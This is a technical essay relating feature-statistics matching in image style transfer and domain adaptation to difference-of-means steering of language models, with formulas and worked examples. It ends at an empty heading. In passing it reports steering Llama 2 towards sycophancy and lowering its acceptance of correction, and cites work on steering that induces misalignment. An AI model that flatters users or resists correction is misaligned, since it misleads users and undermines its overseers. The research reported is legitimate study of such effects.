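# What Feature-Statistics Matching in Style Transfer and Domain Adaptation Teaches About Steering Language Models

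## What are style transfer, domain adaptation and steering?

Style transfer redraws one image, usually a photograph, in the manner of another, usually a painting. Domain adaptation adapts a classifier trained on one kind of data to work on another kind, for which nobody has supplied the correct answers. Steering changes how a language model behaves while it produces text, without retraining it. The three have different aims and grew up in different research communities, but well-known methods for each take the numbers that a neural network computes between input and output, summarise them by a few statistics such as the mean, and push those statistics towards a target. Computer vision researchers have worked this way since at least 2015 and know a good deal about what goes wrong. Language model researchers adopted the simplest version, which moves only the mean, in 2023.

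### Layers, activations and channels

A neural network is a stack of layers. The first layer takes the input as a list of numbers and computes new numbers from it, and each later layer computes from the previous layer's numbers. The last layer gives the output, such as a label for an image or a probability for every possible next word. The numbers that units inside the network output for a given input are called activations (vision researchers usually say "features"). Activations change with the input, but the weights, which determine what each layer computes, stay fixed after training.

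A convolutional network, the standard image model of the 2010s, applies the same small filters at every position of an image. In *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style*, Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015) write a layer's output as a table $F$, where $F_{ij}$ is the activation of filter $i$ at position $j$. Each row is a feature map, which contains one filter's activations across the whole image. Each column is an activation vector, which contains every filter's activation at one position. Each filter's slot in that vector is called a channel. A layer with 512 filters and a 28 by 28 grid of positions therefore produces 784 activation vectors of 512 numbers each from a single image.

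Most language models are transformers, which work on tokens (words or pieces of words). Every token starts as a vector, its embedding. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the model as then applying a series of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, followed by an MLP layer, which works on each token separately. Both layers add their output to a running total called the residual stream, which consists of the original embedding plus the outputs of all previous layers. For each token, the residual stream is a vector of 1,600 numbers in GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, and 4,096 in the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, which has 32 blocks. So at every layer, this Llama 2 model represents a 50-token prompt as 50 vectors of 4,096 numbers, much as a convolutional network represents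 an image as one vector per position.

A channel in a transformer is one coordinate of such a vector, though the word fits a little less well here than in a convolutional network, where each channel belongs to a particular filter. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the residual stream, along with every matrix that interacts with it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged, so in principle no single coordinate has to mean anything.

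### Mean, variance, covariance and Gram matrix

Suppose a layer has two channels, A and B, and an input produces four activation vectors, one for each of four image positions or four tokens.

| Vector | Channel A | Channel B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | 7 | 4 |

The mean of each channel is its average, which is 4 for A and 2 for B. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. For A the distances are −3, −1, 1 and 3, so the variance is (9 + 1 + 1 + 9)/4 = 5. For B it is 4. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, about 2.24 for A and 2 for B. Covariance measures whether two channels rise and fall together. It is calculated by multiplying A's distance from its mean by B's in each row and averaging the products, which gives (6 − 2 − 2 + 6)/4 = 2. A positive covariance means that A tends to be high where B is high.

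The Gram matrix is the table of summed products between every pair of channels, with no means subtracted: $G_{ij}=\sum_k F_{ik}F_{jk}$. Here the A–A entry is 1 + 9 + 25 + 49 = 84, the B–B entry is 32, and the A–B entry is 0 + 12 + 0 + 28 = 40. Because the means are not subtracted, the Gram matrix mixes information about the means with information about the variances and covariances. Adding 3 to channel B in every row leaves the variances and the covariance unchanged but raises the A–B entry from 40 to 88.

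All of these statistics also ignore order, so shuffling the four rows changes none of the numbers above. For an image, this means that the Gram matrix records which visual elements occur together but not where. Losing the layout is mostly desirable when the goal is to copy a painting's style. However, *Neural Style Transfer*, a review of the field by Jing, Yang and colleagues (2017), notes that it also makes the Gram matrix do badly on regular textures with long-range symmetry.

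### Three problems

Gatys and colleagues took a photograph of the Neckarfront, a riverfront in the German town of Tübingen, and produced versions of it in the style of van Gogh's *The Starry Night*, Munch's *The Scream* and other works. According to Jing and colleagues, earlier programs that placed virtual brush strokes each had to be carefully designed for one style, and those that learned from examples needed pairs of images before and after stylisation, which usually do not exist. The 2015 method needed one photograph, one painting and a network already trained to recognise objects. It represents content by the activations in a high layer, and style by the Gram matrices of several layers. Gatys and colleagues did not claim a clean separation, because usually no image matches both targets perfectly, so the user sets a weight for each.

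Domain adaptation addresses a more practical problem. Kouw and Loog (2018), in *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning*, give the example of a hospital that buys a new MRI scanner. Engineers have already trained a system on thousands of scans from other machines, labelled by radiologists. The system does worse on the new scanner's images, which differ slightly because of the scanner's calibration and manufacturer, and labelling new scans takes time and money. The old, labelled scans are the source domain, and the new scans are the target domain. In the usual "unsupervised" setting, as *PAS* (2026) defines it, the target images are available but their labels are not. *CLIP-Powered Domain Generalization and Domain Adaptation* (2025) reserves the term "domain generalization" for a related problem that is harder in one respect, because even unlabelled target data are missing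 during training.

The losses can be large. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets for measuring them, includes a task of spotting tumours in small patches of lymph-node tissue. A standard network was right on 93.2% of new patches from the hospitals in its training data and on 70.3% of patches from a hospital left out of training. The two figures use different test images, so some of the gap could come from harder slides at the new hospital. Earlier work on similar data suggests that the main difference between hospitals is staining, the dyeing of tissue before it goes under the microscope. In style transfer terms, the stain is the style, because it changes the look of the whole slide, and the tissue is the content.

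Those figures are six years old, and the models have improved. Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, compared twelve pathology foundation models, large networks that serve as a base for many diagnostic tasks, with older convolutional networks. The newer models were consistently more robust, but they still lost accuracy when the test data no longer resembled the training data. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites a test of ten such models that suggests a possible reason. From the activations of nine of the ten, researchers could identify which medical centre an image came from with 93 to 99% accuracy.

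*Return of Frustratingly Easy Domain Adaptation* (Sun, Feng and Saenko, 2015) uses product reviews to show that text has domains too. Learning from book reviews that "turgid" is bad does little to help a classifier recognize that a gadget review is positive when it calls the product "speedy and space saving".

Someone may want a language model that already writes fluent text to flatter less or sound more cheerful. Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples, can do this by changing the model's weights. A prompt leaves the weights alone but may not work reliably. Steering changes the model's activations as it runs. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that steering usually needs less data than fine-tuning, leaves the weights unchanged and takes little computation.

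### Difference-of-means steering, step by step

The method starts with two contrast sets, one of texts that show a behaviour and one of texts that do not. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) builds these sets from multiple-choice questions. One question is whether the model consents to its makers' wish that it use more slang, with (A) for yes and (B) for no. This question appears in both sets, followed by the letter of the compliant answer in one set and by the other letter in the second.

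Next, run every text through the model and record the residual stream at one chosen layer. Panickssery and colleagues recorded it at the answer letter. Then average each set and subtract:

$$v=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^{+}-h_i^{-}\right)=\bar h^{+}-\bar h^{-}$$

Here $h_i^{+}$ and $h_i^{-}$ are the activation vectors for the two versions of question $i$, and $N$ is the number of questions. The second equality holds because the average of the differences is the difference of the averages, so the result is the same however the texts are paired. Using two versions of each question still helps, because both sets then contain the same questions, whose contribution cancels. *Style Vectors for Steering Generative Large Language Models* (Konen, Jentzsch and colleagues, 2024) used unpaired texts, subtracting the mean activation over negative restaurant reviews from the mean over positive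 ones.

Finally, while the model writes, add the vector to the residual stream at the same layer:

$$x'=x+\alpha v$$

The multiplier $\alpha$ is the steering strength, and a negative value pushes away from the behaviour. In the small example, suppose the four vectors in the table come from texts that show the behaviour, with mean (4, 2), and the other set has mean (3, 4). The steering vector is then (1, −2). At strength 2, every token's vector moves by (2, −4), regardless of its original value. Panickssery and colleagues add the steering vector at every token after the user's prompt. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), one of many recent works that use this method, adds it at all token positions.

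The value of $\alpha$ is hard to interpret on its own because the typical size of the residual stream varies with the layer and the model. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) therefore also reports the length of the added vector divided by the average length of the unsteered vectors at that layer. A ratio of 0.1 means that the added vector is one tenth as long as the average unsteered vector.

Steering can have obvious effects. Panickssery and colleagues asked Llama 2 about a proposal to eat only dessert at every meal, and steered it with a vector for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. At strength 2 the model called the proposal a great idea, and at −2 it warned about sugar and fat. They also measured the average probability of the answer that matched each behaviour, on 50 held-out questions. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the probability for corrigibility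 (roughly, willingness to accept correction) was 0.57 without steering, rose to 0.83 at strength 1 and fell to 0.45 at −1. Sycophancy changed much less on this test, and slightly in the wrong direction, from 0.63 without steering to 0.60 at strength 1.

This form of steering dates from two 2023 works. In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) introduced activation addition, which uses a single pair of prompts. They subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love" and added the difference to the model's activations. The model, which had completed "I hate you because" with an insult, then called the person beautiful instead. Contrastive activation addition, the method of Panickssery and colleagues, replaced the single pair with hundreds to average out noise, and Raj was still studying this version in November 2026. Turner and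 colleagues cite earlier work that found steering vectors for language models by optimisation, which is slower, and work on image generators in which adding a "smile" direction to the internal numbers made faces smile. Li and colleagues had independently used a difference of means, inside selected attention heads, to make a model more truthful.

### Four difficulties to follow

Pushing activations towards a target can damage the output. Konen and colleagues found that their model sometimes wrote nonsense when the steering strength was too high, and Panickssery and colleagues limited their multipliers because larger ones reduced text quality. An artifact is damage of this kind, in an image or in text, that comes from neither the input nor the target.

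A subtler failure is content leakage, which can happen in two ways. The output can lose the input's content, as when Gatys and colleagues weighted style heavily and got a texture in the painter's manner with hardly any of the photograph left. The output can also pick up subject matter from the examples. Turner and colleagues made one of their vectors from the sentence "I talk about weddings constantly" and its negation. The steered model did bring up weddings, but it also wrote about how "you're supposed to talk about weddings", which is close to the example's wording.

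The layer must also be chosen, and theory gives little guidance. Jing and colleagues report that different layers can give very different images. In language models, steering toward the wedding topic worked best at layer 6 of GPT-2-XL. The best layer was about 13 for the behaviours in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and 18 to 20 for Konen and colleagues' styles in a model of similar size.

An intervention that works on the examples at hand may also fail on the next input. The tumour classifier at the new hospital is one example. Steering vectors are another. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites earlier research which found that the same vector can work on some prompts, do nothing on others, and produce the opposite of the intended behaviour on others still.

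## How did vision research match feature statistics?

Gatys and colleagues changed the pixels of a picture, over hundreds of small corrections, until its activations had the statistics they wanted. Later style transfer methods instead edit the activations directly in a single step, which is far faster and much closer to steering. Domain adaptation researchers studied the same statistics during the same years, and in 2017 one group proved that the original style transfer loss is a special case of a distance already common in domain adaptation.

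### Optimising the picture

The object-recognition network in this method is VGG-19, and its weights stay fixed. Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2016), in *Image Style Transfer Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, run the photograph through the network and record its activations $P$ at one fairly high layer. Then they run the painting through and record its Gram matrix $A$ at each of five layers, from the bottom of the network to near the top. The picture they want to make starts as random noise. It has activations $F$ and Gram matrices $G$ at the same layers, and two losses measure how far these are from their targets. The content loss compares activations one by one:

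$$L_{\text{content}}=\frac12\sum_{i,j}\left(F_{ij}-P_{ij}\right)^2$$

The style loss compares Gram matrices entry by entry. For a layer with $N$ channels and $M$ positions it is

$$E=\frac{1}{4N^2M^2}\sum_{i,j}\left(G_{ij}-A_{ij}\right)^2$$

The total loss is $\alpha$ times the content loss plus $\beta$ times the average of $E$ over the five layers.

Training a network usually involves using backpropagation to calculate how a small change in each weight would change the loss. Gatys and colleagues use it to calculate how a small change in each pixel would change the loss. An optimiser then adjusts all the pixels to lower the loss, and the cycle repeats. For the pictures in the 2016 paper, $\beta$ was between 200 and 2,000 times $\alpha$. Starting from the photograph or the painting instead of noise pulled the layout slightly towards that image but otherwise made little difference.

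At a given layer, the gradient of the style loss pushes the activation vector $f_j$ at position $j$ in the direction $-(G-A)f_j$, at least for the active units. The matrix $G-A$ is the same at every position, so the style loss applies one rule to the whole image. Only the content loss has a separate target for each position.

### Why the Gram matrix loss is a distance between distributions

Li, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Demystifying Neural Style Transfer*, wanted to know why a Gram matrix should capture style at all. Their answer uses maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two sets of samples. To calculate it, turn every sample $x$ into a longer list of numbers $\phi(x)$, average the lists over each set, and take the squared distance between the two averages:

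$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\left\|\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi(x_i)-\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\phi(y_j)\right\|^2$$

If $\phi$ leaves $x$ as it is, this is just the squared distance between the two means. Now let $\phi(x)$ list the products of all pairs of entries of $x$, so that the vector (3, 4) becomes (9, 12, 12, 16), and count the activation vector at each image position as one sample. In the small example with four vectors, the products average 21, 10, 10 and 8. These are the entries of the Gram matrix (84, 40, 40 and 32) divided by 4. In general, the average of $\phi$ over $M$ positions is the Gram matrix divided by $M$. Gatys and colleagues resize the painting to match the photograph, so both images have the same $M$, and

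$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\sum_{i,j}\left(\frac{G_{ij}}{M}-\frac{A_{ij}}{M}\right)^2=\frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{i,j}\left(G_{ij}-A_{ij}\right)^2=4N^2E$$

So the style loss is the squared MMD, up to a constant.

Nobody has to write out $\phi$, which would have 262,144 entries for a layer with 512 channels. Expanding the square in the definition leaves only inner products between pairs of samples, and these are easy to compute:

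$$\phi(x)\cdot\phi(y)=\sum_{i,j}x_ix_jy_iy_j=\Big(\sum_i x_iy_i\Big)^2=(x\cdot y)^2$$

A function that gives such inner products directly is called a kernel, and $(x\cdot y)^2$ is a polynomial kernel of degree two. Li and colleagues prove the result by starting from the Gram matrix loss, expanding it, and reordering its sums until every term is a value of this kernel.

The result also explains why the style loss ignores layout, since each position is one sample and a set of samples has no order. The output keeps the photograph's layout because the content loss compares each position with the same position in the photograph. However, a unit in a high layer responds to a large patch of the image, so the arrangement inside the patch affects its activation. When Li and colleagues generated textures from the style loss alone, the higher layers gave coarser patterns.

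It also makes style transfer a kind of domain adaptation. One painting at one layer is a "domain", and each position is a sample, so a 14 by 14 grid gives 196 samples. Ordinary domain adaptation treats each image as one sample and changes the classifier or its input features. Gatys and colleagues change the image instead.

If the style loss is an MMD, other kernels should work too, and Li and colleagues tried several. The linear kernel $x\cdot y$, which compares only the means, took less computation and gave pictures they considered comparable. They also tried a loss that matches each channel's mean and standard deviation. The evidence is mostly example pictures. Their broader conclusion, that style is the distribution of activations, goes further than the algebra supports, because the kernel $(x\cdot y)^2$ compares only second moments, which quite different distributions can share.

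### AdaIN: rescaling and shifting each channel

Optimising every picture separately is slow. Other groups had trained networks that produce a stylised picture in one pass, but each network could handle only one style or a fixed set of them. Huang and Belongie (2017), in *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization*, removed this restriction by editing the activations directly. For each channel, with content activations $x$ and style activations $y$, they compute

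$$\mathrm{AdaIN}(x,y)=\sigma(y)\,\frac{x-\mu(x)}{\sigma(x)}+\mu(y)$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation over all positions in one image. Channel A in the small example has the values 1, 3, 5 and 7. If the same channel has mean 10 in the painting and twice the standard deviation, AdaIN turns these values into 4, 8, 12 and 16. The highest value is still at the same position, so the pattern across the image survives. Huang and Belongie give the example of a channel that detects a certain kind of brushstroke. A painting full of such strokes has a high average in that channel, and after AdaIN the photograph's activations have the same high average, arranged as in the photograph.

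AdaIN has nothing to train, but something has to turn the edited activations back into a picture. The encoder is the first part of VGG-19, again with fixed weights. The decoder is roughly its mirror image, and Huang and Belongie trained it on about 80,000 photographs and a similar number of paintings. Its training loss has two parts. One runs the finished picture back through the encoder and penalises any distance from the edited activations. The other penalises differences from the painting in the channel means and standard deviations at four layers. A new painting needs no further training. The user can also choose a strength $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 by mixing the original and edited activations before decoding:

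$$(1-\alpha)\,x+\alpha\,\mathrm{AdaIN}(x,y)$$

Huang and Belongie's method took 0.065 seconds for a 512 by 512 picture, compared with 46.75 for Gatys's, and 0.018 seconds for a 256 by 256 picture, compared with 14.17. That makes it 700 to 800 times faster, not counting the time to encode the painting, which is needed only once per style. It matched the painting's channel means and standard deviations somewhat less closely, about as well as Gatys's method does after 50 to 100 iterations. Huang and Belongie normally ran Gatys's method for 500.

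Huang and Belongie also tested why these two statistics matter. Earlier one-pass networks had worked much better with instance normalization, which sets each channel's mean and standard deviation to learned values separately for every image. The accepted explanation was that it removes differences in contrast. But when they trained networks on photographs that all had the same contrast, instance normalization still helped as much. When they trained on photographs converted to a single style, most of the benefit disappeared. This suggests that the means and standard deviations carry much of what people call style, not just contrast.

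### Whitening and coloring: matching the covariance too

AdaIN treats each channel separately, so the correlations between channels are still those of the photograph. A different group, Li, Fang and colleagues (2017), in *Universal Style Transfer via Feature Transforms*, replaced them as well. Let $\mu_c$ and $\Sigma_c$ be the mean and covariance matrix of the content activations, and $\mu_s$ and $\Sigma_s$ those of the style activations. The whitening step subtracts the mean and removes the correlations:

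$$z=\Sigma_c^{-1/2}(x-\mu_c)$$

The coloring step imposes the correlations and the mean of the painting:

$$x'=\Sigma_s^{1/2}z+\mu_s$$

The matrix powers can be computed from the eigendecomposition $\Sigma=EDE^\top$. The columns of $E$ are directions along which the activations are uncorrelated, and the diagonal matrix $D$ holds the variance along each. $\Sigma^{-1/2}=ED^{-1/2}E^\top$ divides by the standard deviation along each direction, and $\Sigma^{1/2}=ED^{1/2}E^\top$ multiplies by it. In the small example, whitening gives (−1.21, −0.73), (−0.73, 1.21), (0.73, −1.21) and (1.21, 0.73). Both channels now have mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is 0. After coloring, the covariance is $\Sigma_s^{1/2}\,I\,\Sigma_s^{1/2}=\Sigma_s$, as intended. If neither image had correlations between channels, the two steps together would be exactly AdaIN.

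Li and colleagues decoded some whitened activations into images to see what whitening preserved. The overall structure remained, but the stroke patterns in *The Starry Night* were gone.

The whitening and coloring method trains its decoders only to reconstruct ordinary images from VGG-19 activations, so training involves no paintings and no style loss. It uses five decoders, one for each of five layers. It whitens and colors the features at the highest layer first, decodes the result, and repeats the process at the next layer down. In a study with 80 participants and 1,200 votes, the method received 30.3% of the votes, AdaIN 24.9% and Gatys's method 16.4%. It took 0.83 seconds per picture, while AdaIN took 0.20. The vote does not isolate the effect of matching the covariance, though, because the method transformed features at five layers and AdaIN at one.

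### Matching statistics for domain adaptation

Domain adaptation methods aim to improve a classifier on the target domain, whereas style transfer produces a picture. They usually compute feature statistics over a set of images, with each image represented by one activation vector from a late layer of the network.

CORAL (correlation alignment), which Sun and colleagues published in 2015, uses the same two matrix steps as whitening and coloring. They first normalise the features so that both domains have mean 0. Then they whiten the source activations and recolor them with the covariance of the target domain:

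$$x'=C_T^{1/2}\,C_S^{-1/2}\,x$$

Here $C_S$ and $C_T$ are the source and target covariance matrices, each with the identity matrix added to keep the inverse stable. The algorithm is four lines of code and takes less than a minute on a laptop for a few thousand images with 4,096 channels. The only part that needs training is a linear classifier, which Sun and colleagues train on the transformed source activations with the source labels, then apply to the unchanged target activations. They argue that whitening both domains instead fails because the two domains probably vary along different directions.

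The Office dataset contains pictures of 31 kinds of office object from three domains: Amazon, a webcam and a digital SLR camera. CORAL raised accuracy from 65.5% to 69.4% on average across the six source-target pairs, and from 53.0% to 61.9% with Amazon as the source and webcam pictures as the target. Accuracy between the webcam and the SLR camera was already near 95% or higher, so there was little left to gain.

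CORAL leaves the network itself alone. Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, instead train the whole network to produce activations with similar covariances in both domains. In each training step they take a batch of source images and a batch of target images, compute the two covariance matrices, and add to the usual classification loss the penalty

$$\ell_{\text{CORAL}}=\frac{1}{4d^2}\left\|C_S-C_T\right\|_F^2$$

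where $d$ is the number of channels and the double bars mean the sum of the squared entries. The penalty would be useless alone, because the network could bring it to zero by mapping every image to the same point. The classification loss on the labelled source images prevents this. Sun and Saenko set the weight of the penalty so that the two losses were about equal at the end of training. Average accuracy on Office was 72.1%, compared with 70.1% without adaptation.

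Deep adaptation networks match more than the covariance. In *Learning Transferable Features with Deep Adaptation Networks*, Long, Cao and colleagues (2015) penalise the MMD between source and target activations, using a weighted mixture of kernels chosen so that the distance is zero only if the two distributions are identical. In principle this covers every moment, which the kernel $(x\cdot y)^2$ does not. The network is AlexNet, which has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. Long and colleagues freeze the first three convolutional layers, fine-tune the other two, and apply the MMD penalty to the fully connected layers, reasoning that late layers are the most specific to their training data. Computing MMD exactly requires comparing every pair of samples, so they estimate it from groups of two source and two target images, and the amount of computation then grows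 linearly with the number of images.

The published numbers don't make clear whether the extra moments helped. Sun and Saenko report 71.3% for this method on Office, slightly below the 72.1% for their own, but they applied it only to the last layer. Another paper from 2016 reports 72.9% for it, slightly above Sun and Saenko's method.

That paper is Li, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Revisiting Batch Normalization For Practical Domain Adaptation*, from the group that later proved the Gram matrix result, and its own method is the simplest of all. Many networks contain batch normalization layers, which compute for each channel

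$$y=\gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta$$

with learned constants $\gamma$ and $\beta$. During training, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation over the current batch of images. Afterwards the network uses stored values from the whole training set. AdaBN (adaptive batch normalization) replaces the stored values in every such layer with the mean and standard deviation over the target images. It changes no weights and needs no labels. At any one layer, the effect is the same as applying AdaIN to give the target activations the mean and standard deviation of the source, and then running the original network.

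Li and colleagues had reason to expect this to work. They took batches of 64 images from two datasets and gave a linear classifier only the channel means and variances of each batch. The classifier identified which dataset each batch came from with almost perfect accuracy.

AdaBN's clearest gain was in finding clouds in satellite images. Li and colleagues trained a network on images from one satellite, GF2, and tested it on images from two others with different sensors. They measured the average overlap between predicted and true regions, where 100% is perfect. AdaBN raised this score from 38.95% to 64.50% on images from the satellite GF1, and from 14.54% to 29.66% on images from Tianhui, which is still low. On Office, average accuracy rose only from 75.5% to 76.7%, and accuracy fell slightly when Amazon pictures were the target. A new sensor probably changes colour and brightness in much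 the same way across a whole image, and a shift and a rescaling can undo that sort of difference.

Li and colleagues give two reasons not to match covariances at every layer. A batch usually contains fewer images than a layer has channels, so the covariance matrix has no inverse. Even if it had one, inverting such matrices throughout the network would take a lot of computation.

| Method | What it matches | One sample is | What changes |
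|---|---|---|---|
| Gatys | Gram matrices at five layers | a position in an image | the pixels |
| AdaIN | mean and standard deviation of each channel | a position in an image | activations, with a decoder trained on photographs and paintings |
| Whitening and coloring | mean and covariance | a position in an image | activations, with decoders trained only to reconstruct images |
| CORAL | covariance, after removing the means | an image | source activations and a linear classifier |
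| Deep CORAL | covariance | an image | all the network's weights |
| Deep adaptation networks | MMD with several kernels | an image | weights from the fourth layer up |
| AdaBN | mean and variance of each channel | a position in a target image | stored statistics only |

### Statistics matching in 2025 and 2026

Style transfer now mostly uses large image generators, in which attention often transfers the style, as matching feature statistics used to. In an attention layer, each position compares its query with the keys of other positions and collects their values. Lee, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Training-Free Style-Personalization via Scale-wise Autoregressive Model*, found that the queries in their generator mainly carry content. They therefore keep the content image's queries and add the style image's keys and values, without explicitly matching means or covariances.

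Some recent work still uses the older statistics alongside attention. In *MotifFlow*, Xie and Kitahara (2026) use FLUX.1, which turns noise into an image step by step. They work out which noise would have produced the photograph, give it the channel statistics of the painting's noise, and generate from there while the attention layers read from the painting. During generation, they also adjust the image so that the Gram matrices of its fine detail match the painting's, and they apply a second adjustment based on attention. With attention alone, 29.6% of the results fell below their threshold for resemblance to the style. Adding both adjustments reduced this to 1.2%, though the second may account for most of the improvement. They also measure texture by comparing Gram matrices from VGG-19, the network that Gatys and colleagues used in 2015.

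AdaIN is still convenient for producing images in bulk. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) uses it to make datasets for testing whether classifiers can cope with a change of style, mainly because it is fast, taking 0.020 seconds per image on a laptop graphics card.

Matching means and covariances has also become a way to train image generators. The usual score for a generator is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the activations of real and generated images in a network called Inception. *Improving Medical Image Generative Models with Fréchet Distance Loss* (2026) gives the general formula, with $r$ for real and $g$ for generated images:

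$$\mathrm{FD}=\|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

$\mathrm{Tr}$ is the sum of the diagonal entries. For a single channel, the distance reduces to $(\mu_r-\mu_g)^2+(\sigma_r-\sigma_g)^2$, which is the loss Li and colleagues tried for style transfer in 2017. For years researchers considered the distance impractical as a training loss, but *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, April 2026) showed that it works. After further training with this loss, a generator that produces an image in a single step reached an FID of 0.72 (lower is better) on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. The score is weak evidence that the images look better, because the training minimised the same distance in the same network that FID uses. However, Yang and colleagues report better visual quality after training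 on activations from other networks.

Two papers from later in 2026 address the limits of this loss. *Representation Distribution Matching for One-Step Visual Generation* points out that means and covariances can match almost perfectly while the generated images still have flaws, and it compares other distances between the distributions. *AdvFD* keeps the Fréchet distance but trains a second network to find activations in which real and generated images differ. That network could increase the distance without revealing any new difference, just by making all its activations larger. Whitening the activations with the mean and covariance of the real images prevents this.

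*LASA* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a recent example from adaptation, where the task is to label every pixel of street scenes in weather and lighting absent from the training images. Zhu and colleagues describe two standard approaches based on feature statistics. One randomises the style of the training images or their activations, and the other normalises style away. They argue that the first can blur the boundaries between categories and that the second removes details the classifier needs. Their method derives target activations from short descriptions such as "a car in rain". In each channel, it gives the highest target value to the position with the highest original value, the second highest to the second, and so on. This keeps the order of the positions, as AdaIN does, but matches the channel's whole distribution rather than only its mean and standard deviation. They use this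 step only during training, and leave a random half of the activations unchanged to avoid distorting the features.

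## Is steering a language model the same operation?

AdaIN, whitening and coloring, and CORAL all multiply an activation vector by a matrix and add a constant. Difference-of-means steering does the same with the identity matrix, so it only adds a constant. A formula from optimal transport includes steering and AdaIN as special cases, and often whitening and coloring too. The algebra is therefore the same, but the two fields take their statistics from different places and pass the edited activations to different kinds of network, and some guarantees that hold for images do not hold for text.

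### The transport map between two Gaussians

A Gaussian distribution is the familiar bell curve, or its extension to several channels. Its mean and covariance describe it completely. Suppose the source activations follow a Gaussian with mean $m_1$ and covariance $\Sigma_1$, and the target is a Gaussian with mean $m_2$ and covariance $\Sigma_2$. Many maps turn one into the other. The optimal transport map does it with the smallest average squared distance between each point and its destination:

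$$T(x)=m_2+A(x-m_1),\qquad A=\Sigma_1^{-1/2}\left(\Sigma_1^{1/2}\,\Sigma_2\,\Sigma_1^{1/2}\right)^{1/2}\Sigma_1^{-1/2}$$

The new mean is $m_2$, because $x-m_1$ averages zero. The new covariance is $A\Sigma_1A^\top$. Since $A$ is symmetric, the inner factors cancel:

$$A\Sigma_1A=\Sigma_1^{-1/2}\left(\Sigma_1^{1/2}\,\Sigma_2\,\Sigma_1^{1/2}\right)\Sigma_1^{-1/2}=\Sigma_2$$

The average squared distance that a point travels is the Fréchet distance, which researchers use to score image generators.

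If the two covariances are equal, the expression in brackets is $\Sigma^2$, its square root is $\Sigma$, and $A$ is the identity. The map is then

$$T(x)=x+(m_2-m_1)$$

which is difference-of-means steering at strength 1. Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering*, and *One Vector or Many?* (2026) both describe steering this way before going on to maps built from several clusters.

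If the channels are uncorrelated in both distributions, $A$ is diagonal and each channel gets

$$T(x)=\sigma_2\,\frac{x-m_1}{\sigma_1}+m_2$$

This is AdaIN's formula. Huang and Belongie calculate the means and standard deviations over the positions of one photograph and one painting, whereas in steering we would calculate them from two collections of texts.

Vision researchers had the full formula by 2019. *Wasserstein Style Transfer* (Mroueh, 2019) and *A Closed-form Solution to Universal Style Transfer* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) used it to restyle pictures. *Concentration bounds for linear Monge mapping estimation and optimal transport domain adaptation* (Flamary, Lounici and Ferrari, 2019) used it to adapt classifiers, and proved that the error in estimating the map shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ for $n$ samples, so halving the error takes about four times as many samples.

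Real activations are not exactly Gaussian, as Mroueh acknowledges. The map still gives them the target's mean and covariance, because the calculation above uses only means and covariances. The shape of their distribution may differ from the target's.

Mroueh's paper also interprets AdaIN's strength setting. The mixture $(1-t)\,x+t\,T(x)$ produces the distribution that minimizes the weighted sum of squared transport distances to the content (weight $1-t$) and the style (weight $t$). When $T$ is a mean shift, the mixture is $x+t(m_2-m_1)$, so $t$ is the steering strength. A strength of 1 moves the source mean to the target mean. A strength of 2, which Panickssery and colleagues used in their dessert example, moves it twice that distance, past the target mean.

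### One channel, then two

Suppose one channel has mean 5 and standard deviation 3 in the source texts, and mean 2 and standard deviation 1 in the target texts. A token has activation 11, two standard deviations above the source mean. Difference-of-means steering adds $2-5=-3$ and gives 8, which is six standard deviations above the target mean. If both distributions are Gaussian, about 2.3% of source values are 11 or higher, so about 2.3% of steered values are 8 or higher. Only about one in a billion target values is that high.

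Scaling as well as shifting gives

$$2+\tfrac13(11-5)=4$$

which is two standard deviations above the target mean, the same relative position as before. The cost is a larger change on average. The mean shift moves every value by 3, for an average squared distance of 9, and scaling too raises this to 13.

AdaIN can miss a difference that involves two channels. Let both channels have mean 0 and variance 1 in the source and in the target. They are uncorrelated in the source but have correlation 0.8 in the target. AdaIN finds every mean and standard deviation already correct and changes nothing, and so does a mean shift. Covariance matching uses

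$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.8\\0.8&1\end{pmatrix}^{1/2}\approx\begin{pmatrix}0.89&0.45\\0.45&0.89\end{pmatrix}$$

| Activation vector | After AdaIN | After covariance matching |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1.34, 1.34) |
| (1, −1) | (1, −1) | (0.45, −0.45) |

In the target, the channels usually rise and fall together, so a vector with one high and the other low is unusual. Measured along the direction in which one channel rises as the other falls, (1, −1) is 1.4 standard deviations from the mean in the source but 3.2 in the target. Covariance matching moves it to 1.4 target standard deviations from the mean.

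### Matching the covariance leaves a choice open

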